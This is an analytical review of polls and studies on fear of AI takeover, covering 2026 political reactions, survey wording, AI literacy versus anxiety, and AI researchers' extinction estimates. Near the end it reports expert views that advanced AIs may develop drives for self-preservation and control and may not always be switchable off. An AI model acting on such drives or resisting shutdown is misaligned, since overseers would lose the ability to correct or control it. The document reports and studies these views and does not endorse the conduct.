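By the autumn, politicians were taking sides too. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His tone had changed more than his policy. He did not answer the argument that AI could take over, because a race with China is a reason to build AI quickly only if the winner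 can control it.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. His objection, like Joseph Weizenbaum's to computer judges, would apply even if the machines were perfectly safe and decided well.

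Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was more worried about losing control by accident. In a statement his office published on 30 November, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. He wants an international compact covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Such an agreement could require a company to shut down a model it cannot control, if the company or its inspectors noticed in time, but it could not provide a method for controlling one.

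## Polls on fear of an AI takeover, 2015–2026

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had been following reports that leading AI developers wanted the industry to slow down, according to Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026). In polls that year, the share of people who seemed to think AI might destroy humanity ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, largely because the pollsters asked different questions.

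### Polls before 2024

A 2015 Monmouth University poll found that 44% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 55% were worried.

Between those two polls, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked what would happen if machines could do almost all paid work better than a typical person. Only 12% chose the worst option, an extremely bad outcome that might include human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to choose the one outcome they expected, while Monmouth's respondents could worry about something they thought improbable, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that fear fell sharply after 2015.

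### The wordings of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. The sample was 1,202 people (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Politico had asked how great the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, although the separate answers add up to 63%. Pollsters for the magazine The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is about machines acting on their own, and the Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe is about what the government should do.

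| Poll | Date in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September; US adults | Worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worried |
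| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI "stays under human control" | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September; 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, just as they insure their houses against fires they don't expect. A person could tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned about human survival and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely, without contradicting herself.

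People also agree more readily that AI "could" threaten humanity than that it will destroy it. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of adults were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That August, the same company asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, and 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Voters differ a little from adults in general, but not enough to explain a gap of about 30 points.

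Politico's result depends on which answers one counts. In the poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw more than a moderate risk, and 17% were almost certain. These answers are estimates of risk and don't measure how respondents felt about it. The technology site Futurism nevertheless reported the poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). According to the article, 22% saw a very small risk or none.

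Even questions about whether AI is "likely" to destroy humanity do not produce consistent figures. Android Central reported that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, based on a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Respondents could answer "somewhat likely", which commits them to little. 61% also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. The two are compatible, since Norbert Wiener's war machine could destroy a country without being more intelligent than its generals. But some people may also call almost any scenario somewhat likely when a pollster describes it to them.

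Offering a middle option can change a poll's result. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, while 52% said it did equal amounts of both. Gallup asked about AI's effects in general, but many of the 55% in Quinnipiac's poll would probably have chosen "equal amounts" if it had been an option.

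AP-NORC's figure of about 80% is the highest in the table, but it is poor evidence of fear, because people can want the government to keep AI under control without expecting a takeover. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, a result that varies less with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, even though people could answer "not sure", and TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* reports 71% from a YouGov poll for The Economist. However, people may think AI is moving too fast because of schools or jobs, without fearing a takeover.

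### Whether the fear has grown

Our World in Data points out that pollsters have seldom repeated a question about AI often enough to show a trend. The most useful exception is YouGov's question on whether people are concerned about AI ending the human race. In April 2023, 46% were concerned, and another YouGov poll (2023) found 43% in November. MarketingProfs reports 36% at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

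The ten-point fall from April 2023 to the end of 2024 is too large to be chance, but the rise in spring 2025 only just exceeds what chance could produce in samples of about 1,100. Fear therefore fell while AI systems improved a great deal. The April 2023 poll came within two weeks of the open letter asking companies to pause training their largest models, so people may have been reacting more to the news than to what the systems could do.

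All the autumn polls of 2026 also followed alarming news, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. They may have measured a temporary peak in fear, although some broader opinions hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. Lange notes that this was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but the margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance.

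### Party, age and sex

Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. This change would be hard to explain by knowledge of AI, unless liberals had learned a great deal since 2023 that conservatives had not.

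The gap between the parties already existed in March, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. President Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" that September may have widened it.

The size of the gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. The parties differed more in AP-NORC's poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

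Young Americans are more negative about AI than their elders. A poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in October found that 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were also more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. However, CBS News (2026) found in May that the young were somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though most people of all ages expected it to.

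These age differences are about AI in general, and fear of a takeover may not follow them. Politico found concern about the destruction of humanity in all age groups and among both men and women.

### Jobs and misuse by people

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. People who chose misuse may still fear autonomous AI. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% had that concern without considering autonomous agents the greater danger. Some of them may have been thinking of a person using AI to make a weapon, because the question about survival did not specify that the AI would be acting on its own. The 73% may therefore include people whose concern was not about a takeover.

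More ordinary harms also worry people more intensely than extinction does. In June 2025, YouGov found that 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading AI-made video and audio, and 50% about growing dependence on technology. Only 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race. In April 2023, YouGov found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more people than AI did.

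Many people fear for jobs in the country as a whole. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65% saw a high risk of significant job losses, and 73% saw a high risk of AI being used to hack into secure systems.

Far fewer people are worried about their own jobs. YouGov asked American workers four times between July 2023 and June 2025 whether they were concerned that they might lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and each time 34% or 35% said they were. The share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Like the office workers of the 1950s, many people may expect machines to take jobs, but not their own.

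In AP-NORC's poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which robots "came back and killed everybody". A question that made respondents choose between these fears would record only one of his.

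### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in 25 countries its standard question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, a share that only Italy matched. The median across the countries was 34%, and the share in South Korea was 16%. In many of these countries, women were more concerned than men.

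The market research company Ipsos has found a similar pattern in its yearly surveys. People in English-speaking countries tend to be more nervous about AI, while people in much of Asia tend to be more excited. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in 2025, more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively. Attitudes may have worsened since, at least in Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after the warnings of September 2026.

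None of these international questions is about takeover. A Korean who is excited about AI in daily life may still think it could destroy humanity, as many American users of AI do. Researchers have largely neglected the subject. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The United States was covered in 28% of them, and no other country was covered in as many as 10%. They were surprised to find almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly all mental work. The American figures for takeover fear are therefore a poor guide to what the rest of the world thinks, and are probably higher than those in many other countries.

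### How strongly people feel it

A person who answers "very concerned" may worry about AI often or may not have thought about it until the interviewer called. Pollsters could distinguish the two by asking how often people had worried about AI in the past week, or whether they had done anything differently as a result. Asking people to name their feelings helps a little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who described themselves as angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. But neither figure shows how often people felt that way, or whether fear of a takeover was the reason.

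The Argument's poll suggests that many people who expect a catastrophe don't give it much weight in politics. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25% of all voters thought so and did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% named AI, so people who expected extinction were barely more likely, if at all, to name it than voters overall.

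The Argument took this to mean that they "don't care", but they may expect the catastrophe long after their own lifetimes, or have more urgent problems, such as paying the rent. They may also think that voting won't help. Theusch, the truck driver, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

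## Whether people who know more about AI fear it less

Pollsters often ask people whether they fear AI but seldom test what they know about it. Psychologists and education researchers have often measured both, by giving the same people questionnaires on AI literacy and AI anxiety. In some groups, people who know more are clearly calmer, in others knowledge makes no visible difference, and in a few surveys better-informed people are more worried. Some of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers measured different kinds of knowledge and different fears.

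### What an AI anxiety score contains

Wang and Wang published the best-known questionnaire, the AI Anxiety Scale, in 2019. Respondents rate how far they agree with 21 statements, and the ratings add up to a total and four separate scores:

- learning: feeling anxious about studying AI or having to use it
- job replacement: fearing that AI will take people's jobs, or make people dependent and lazy
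- sociotechnical blindness: fearing misuse, malfunction and machines that get out of control
- AI configuration: finding humanlike machines frightening

A typical statement about learning is "I feel anxious when I have to learn how to use AI technologies/products". In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), 109 students rated 11 of the statements and agreed most strongly that AI may make people "even lazier".

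The sociotechnical score is the closest of the four to takeover fear, though it also covers ordinary misuse by people. Its name comes from an argument by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that people who are anxious about AI forget the humans who design and run it. The name therefore implies, much as the deficit model does, that the fear is a mistake, even though someone who worries that a government will misuse AI has not forgotten the humans involved.

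A high total on the artificial intelligence anxiety scale may have little to do with fear of takeover. In *Impact of Hospital Hierarchy on Nurses’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, nurses averaged 73.7 points, of which 27.8 came from learning anxiety and only 14.4 from the sociotechnical score. Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin (2026), in *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, pooled 15 studies with 4,975 people and found a reliability of 0.95 out of 1, but even a very consistent scale can give the same total to a nurse who dreads a training course and one who dreads autonomous robots.

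Uğur and Dursun (2025) came closer to measuring takeover fear in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. They surveyed 1,151 adults and calculated nine scores, including one for fear of a "cybernetic revolt", with items such as "AI may one day act against human control." The average score for this fear was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly the midpoint. Its correlation with anxiety about jobs was 0.42, so people who have one fear tend to have the other, but each accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other.

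Uğur and Dursun also use a score called sociotechnical blindness, but their sample item is that people often overlook AI's consequences for society. A person could agree with that without feeling afraid, so scores with the same name can measure different things in different studies.

*The Age of Human Comparison With AI* (2026) introduces a separate scale for the fear of being surpassed, on which people rate their anxiety about their own competence compared with AI's. General attitude scales are the least useful here. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reproduces one with five statements, only one of which calls AI "a threat to humans". Someone who agrees with that statement but expects AI to improve her life and work will score as favourable towards AI.

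### People who rate their own literacy

Most studies that find a clear link between AI literacy and less fear measure literacy by asking people to rate themselves. A common questionnaire has 12 statements about being aware of AI, using it, evaluating it and understanding its ethics, including one about being able to use AI skilfully in everyday work. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* instead uses a test of 31 questions, each with one right answer. One question is what makes AI intelligent. The right answer is that it acts rationally to achieve a goal, rather than that it has an artificial brain or can walk and talk.

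Studies ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI far more often than they test it. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors and AI, found that 66 of the 76 studies that measured knowledge used self-ratings.

The correlations between literacy questionnaires and total AI anxiety are mostly negative, but they vary a good deal:

- about −0.5 among college students, in *The influence of college students’ AI literacy on perceived usefulness*
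- −0.43 among 1,482 nursing students, in *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*
- −0.32 among music students, in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*
- −0.18 among 335 trainee teachers, in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*

If the correlation between AI literacy and anxiety about AI is −0.43, about 36% of the more literate half of a group would have above-average anxiety, compared with 64% of the less literate half. That is a large difference for this kind of research.

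Istinye University's *AI Literacy Shapes User Psychology* describes a Turkish study by Gökçer Eskikurt and colleagues with the same pattern. People with higher AI literacy had lower anxiety and better attitudes, while people with stronger beliefs in conspiracy theories had worse attitudes. The university gives no sample size, measure or effect size. It put the result under the heading "Getting to Know AI Reduces Our Fears About It", but comparing people at a single time cannot show that learning about AI reduced anyone's fear.

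Part of the link arises because the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. The literacy scale includes an item on whether people find it hard to learn to use new AI products, and the anxiety scale includes one on whether learning to use them makes people anxious. Someone who finds it hard will probably say yes to both, which lowers her literacy score and raises her anxiety score even if she knows a lot about how AI works. The overlap can't explain the whole link, though, because in a survey of 313 people, those who rated their literacy higher were also less anxious about AI's effects on society. Their lower anxiety partly explained why they accepted AI more readily.

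Confidence probably plays a larger part. The closest available meta-analysis covers self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can manage a task) rather than fear. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of 25,251 students and found a correlation of about 0.5 between AI literacy and self-efficacy. The correlation was higher in studies whose researchers put together their own self-rating scales than in studies that used objective tests.

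Among the nursing students, literacy had a correlation of 0.51 with self-efficacy about AI, and self-efficacy had a correlation of −0.43 with anxiety. Comparing students with equal self-efficacy would weaken the correlation between literacy and anxiety from −0.43 to about −0.28, and literacy would account for 8% of the variation in anxiety instead of 19%. If knowing about AI makes students confident, and confidence makes them calm, this adjustment removes some of the real benefit of knowledge. But if confident people simply rate themselves highly on everything, even 8% is too high.

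Self-ratings do contain some information about knowledge. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,013 Germans rated their knowledge of AI and then judged 15 statements about AI-written text as true or false. People who rated themselves higher had more positive attitudes to AI and did moderately better on the test. The test was hard for almost everyone, since 12% got nothing right and only two people got 14 right.

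Some groups don't fit the pattern. Akbay, Karakoç Topal and Bostan Sarıoğlan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Anxiety Levels of Pre-service Science Teachers*, found no significant link between the two among 136 Turkish trainee science teachers. The correlation among the other trainee teachers was only −0.18, and a sample of 136 would miss one that weak almost half the time, so the two results hardly conflict. The hospital nurses' results are harder to explain. Nurses at the largest hospitals rated their AI literacy slightly higher than nurses elsewhere did, but their anxiety scores averaged 85 points, compared with 61 elsewhere. They may have worked around more AI, which could raise both scores.

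*The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* suggests another reason why a link between knowledge and fear might disappear. Staff who said they knew more about AI saw about as many barriers to using it as other staff did, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.03. A hospital manager told the researchers, "The more we know, the more critically we approach AI." On the manager's account, people who learn about AI lose some worries and gain others, such as error rates and legal liability. The researchers also found that many people who said they knew a lot about AI understood it only at a popular-science level.

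### People who took a test

The best evidence on how tested knowledge of AI relates to fear of a takeover comes from a marketing study, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). The researchers gave 1,000 people a 17-question test and asked how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity, and take away their ability to connect with each other. People who scored higher were less afraid, by an average of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each additional right answer. Someone with 15 right answers would therefore, on average, be about half a point less afraid than someone with 10.

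That is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.11. About 46% of the more knowledgeable half would have above-average fear, compared with 54% of the less knowledgeable half. A 17-question test measures knowledge imperfectly, which weakens the correlation. But even if half the variation in test scores were noise, the true correlation would be only about −0.16, and knowledge would account for about 2.5% of the variation in fear.

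General knowledge, rather than knowledge of AI, could also explain a link this weak. In another of Tully and colleagues' samples, scores on the same test had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. If general knowledge had a correlation of −0.22 with fear of AI, it could account for the whole result. Tully and colleagues also combined the four fears into a single score, and only one of them is plainly about takeover.

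Petrova (2026), in *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression*, describes a study of a milder fear, that of falling behind other people in using AI. The psychologist Chi-Lin Yu measured this fear in 557 American adults and gave them a 20-question test on how language models work, data privacy and bias in algorithms. People with higher scores were less afraid. Their general attitude to AI, including concern about loss of control, did not predict this fear, so it seems quite separate from takeover fear. Petrova doesn't report how strong the link with knowledge was.

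*Is Fear Born of Ignorance?* (Sabus, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri, 2025) reports a survey of 1,004 British journalists in late 2024. They answered six questions testing their knowledge of AI and said how far they saw it as an opportunity for journalism and as a threat to it. On average, they saw it as more of a threat. Those who knew more were more likely to see an opportunity, with a standardised coefficient of 0.165. This measure is similar to a correlation, but allows for personality and for how much AI the journalist's newsroom used. Knowledge had no significant relation to seeing AI as a threat.

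A six-question test is crude, but it detected the link between knowledge of AI and seeing it as an opportunity, so it would probably have detected an equally strong link with seeing AI as a threat. It might have missed one as weak as the −0.11 that Tully and colleagues found. Journalists in newsrooms that used more AI did see it as less of a threat, but this may be because newsrooms that are less worried about AI adopt it sooner.

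If learning about AI makes people see more opportunity in it but no less threat, AI courses for journalists could make them more enthusiastic and leave them just as worried. Robert Lee's 1963 survey similarly found that people's approval of computers was independent of their unease about them.

### Welcoming AI and fearing it

Tully and colleagues mainly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, which seems to contradict their finding that these people were also more afraid of it. In a sample of 1,006 people that matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and region, those who scored lower on a 25-question test were more willing to let AI rather than a person write a funny story, plan a date or train new employees. The correlation between score and willingness was about −0.32. Among 234 undergraduates, those who knew less were more inclined to have AI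 help with their essays and poems.

Most of the people Tully and colleagues asked did not expect this result. Of 301 people asked online, 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, as did all 36 executives consulted at a European insurance company.

Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can judge whether a joke is funny, someone who knows little about AI may suppose that it has a sense of humour and be astonished. Someone who knows more will think of patterns in data and be less amazed. Low scorers did agree more that AI seems like wizardry, and reported more awe at it.

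A further experiment supports this. Low scorers were again keener on AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but high scorers were keener on it for tasks that needed only abilities people readily attribute to machines, such as logic or calculation. If low scorers just liked gadgets in general, they would have been keener on AI for both kinds of task. The evidence that awe causes the enthusiasm is weaker, because Tully and colleagues measured both in the same survey, and people who already like AI may describe it in grander terms.

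Awe and fear go together easily. A person who thinks a chatbot has a personality may enjoy asking it for advice and also wonder what it might do if it turned against people. Someone who sees it as a system for predicting words may find it neither exciting nor frightening. So people who understand AI can be less keen on it, as headlines report, without fearing it more, and Tully and colleagues found that they feared it slightly less.

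A second reason to separate willingness to use AI from fear of it is that the journalists who saw AI as a threat used it at work about as much as those who did not. A reporter may use a tool she thinks will ruin her profession because her editor expects faster copy.

Some kinds of knowledge also make people warier of particular uses of AI. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood more about AI ethics found the proposed uses slightly less acceptable, while practical skill with AI made almost no difference. A course on bias and a course on writing prompts might both raise a student's AI literacy score but could have opposite effects on what she wants AI to do.

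### Knowledge and the fear of losing work

TNW's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most* describes a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 people in Germany. About 43% of those with very strong AI knowledge expected that AI could soon take over their work, a higher share than among people who knew less. TNW doesn't give the figure for the less knowledgeable, so the size of the difference is unknown. It also doesn't say how the survey measured knowledge, which may have been self-rated.

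TNW's headline says that these people fear AI most, but the figure measures expectation rather than fear. A programmer may expect AI to take over her work without fearing it, because she looks forward to the change or has another job lined up. The survey also found that people worried more about false answers and data protection than about superintelligence, which only 40% thought likely.

Knowledge may not produce the expectation, either. People who know a lot about AI often write text, code or reports for a living, which AI does especially well. A bricklayer who knew just as much might feel safe. In their review of public attitudes, Biały and colleagues note some evidence that people familiar with the tasks AI automates support it less. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who do the same job but know different amounts about AI. The survey of British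 journalists came close to this, and found no significant link between how much they knew about AI and how threatened they felt.

Still, knowing more about AI could plausibly make people more likely to expect to lose work but less afraid of a takeover. In Tully and colleagues' sample of 1,000, people with higher scores thought AI was capable of more, including driving a car, writing a news article and composing a song (the correlation was about 0.15). Someone who believes this has more reason to expect employers to replace people with AI. If they also think AI can do all this without feelings or wishes of its own, they have less reason to fear machines turning on humans, although Norbert Wiener's argument about badly chosen goals would still apply.

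The evidence on experience with AI is also mixed. Uğur and Dursun asked whether people used AI but did not test their knowledge. Users were somewhat more anxious about AI in general than non-users, by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their fear of a revolt. People who had used AI for six years or more feared a revolt more than beginners did, but there were only 55 of them, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile, such as those linking willingness to learn about AI with much higher anxiety in one analysis and lower anxiety in another. Overall, the study does not clearly show that using AI made these people calmer.

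### Sorting the results

| Fear | Self-rated knowledge | Tested knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI anxiety in total, much of it about learning | Usually less anxiety, from −0.18 to about −0.5 | – |
| Falling behind other people | – | Less fear, strength not reported (Petrova) |
| Losing work, or a threat to one's profession | Stronger expectation of losing work, if the groups in TNW are self-rated | No significant link (Sabus and colleagues) |
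| Harm to humanity, including takeover | – | Slightly less fear, about −0.11 (Tully and colleagues) |

The studies disagree much less when sorted this way. All the strong links come from studies that use self-rated literacy and total anxiety scores, where confidence and overlapping questions both strengthen the correlation. In studies that tested people's knowledge, those who knew more were either slightly less afraid or no different.

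The takeover row of the table also has only one result, which comes from an online sample and combines the fear that AI will turn against humans with three other fears. Researchers have often studied students' and nurses' anxiety about learning to use AI, the modern version of computer anxiety, but they have rarely studied whether people who understand AI are less afraid that it will escape control.

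### Lessons from other technologies

Researchers have studied attitudes to other technologies for much longer. In 2008, Allum and colleagues tested the deficit model, which claims that people who know less about science are warier of it, by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science, with a correlation of about 0.08 after allowing for other differences between them. The link was similar across countries but varied more between technologies. This supports the model's claim, but knowledge accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The link between tested knowledge of AI and fear of it is about as weak.

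A weak average effect can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Kahan and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, tested 1,540 American adults on scientific facts and reasoning with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change was. Overall, higher scorers were very slightly less concerned. But high scorers were a little more concerned than low scorers among people who favoured equality and collective action, and clearly less concerned among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores.

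Kahan and colleagues argued that people use their abilities to defend their own group's beliefs. A voter may lose friends over her opinion about climate change, even though that opinion has no effect on the climate. The study can't prove this argument, because better-informed people may also have had better reasons for trusting different experts. Under either explanation, the result is a serious problem for the deficit model, which predicts that people on both sides will move towards the experts as they learn.

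Fear of an AI takeover may be starting to divide people in the same way. In YouGov's polls, concern that AI might end humanity has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. If the gap between the two groups is widest among people who know most about AI, the correlation of −0.11 is an average across groups that knowledge affects differently. A researcher could check this by giving a few thousand people a good test of AI knowledge, asking them about takeover and jobs separately, and comparing the results for liberals and conservatives.

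## Whether AI researchers fear it less than the public

If understanding AI makes people calmer, the people who build and study it should be among the calmest. Surveys partly support this. Researchers worry less than the public about jobs and about AI in general, but many think there is a real chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed the researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people did, a response rate of 15%. The survey included a question on how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of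 16.2%.

A few very high answers raise the mean a lot but hardly affect the median, which is the middle answer. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, with the two highest answers accounting for nearly three-quarters of the mean. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in twenty, or that researchers on average put it at about one in six.

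Neither figure reflects a firm belief. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference, perhaps because a specific disaster is easier to imagine.

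AI researchers are also not trained forecasters. In 2023 they estimated that AI would have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help in about 27 years. Three years later Claude and Levent Alpöge solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. The proof doesn't strictly count because Alpöge helped, but the forecast now looks far too slow.

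The survey's organisers ran it again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the extinction question and still used the 2023 answers to represent researchers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower one while 38% chose a faster one. Researchers have probably become more cautious since then, but the size of the change is uncertain because the surveys asked different questions. They may now be close to the public on the pace of development,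 since CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Experts and the public in 2024

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked both groups the same questions. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences were about ethics, law or business, so not all the experts were engineers. Two-thirds worked at universities, 40% were students and 74% were men. Only 12% of the experts on Pew's list took part.

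The table combines the center's results with those in its chapter on risks, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). "Very" includes people who answered "extremely".

| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
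| Very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| AI is very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| Very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Very concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
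| AI will harm elections | 50% | 61% |

Experts worried much less than the public about their own prospects, jobs and human connection, but at least as much about false information, bias and elections. The question about major harm is the closest to takeover fear, though some people may have been thinking of weapons or accidents. Major harm was unlikely according to 46% of experts and 18% of the public, but just over half of the experts did not say so.

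### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics, and found that their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of the sample agreed), that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%), and that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%). People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%), and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

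Experts who knew the ideas of AI safety research leaned towards the agent view. Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to remain tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others, but the first group was so small that this difference could easily be chance.

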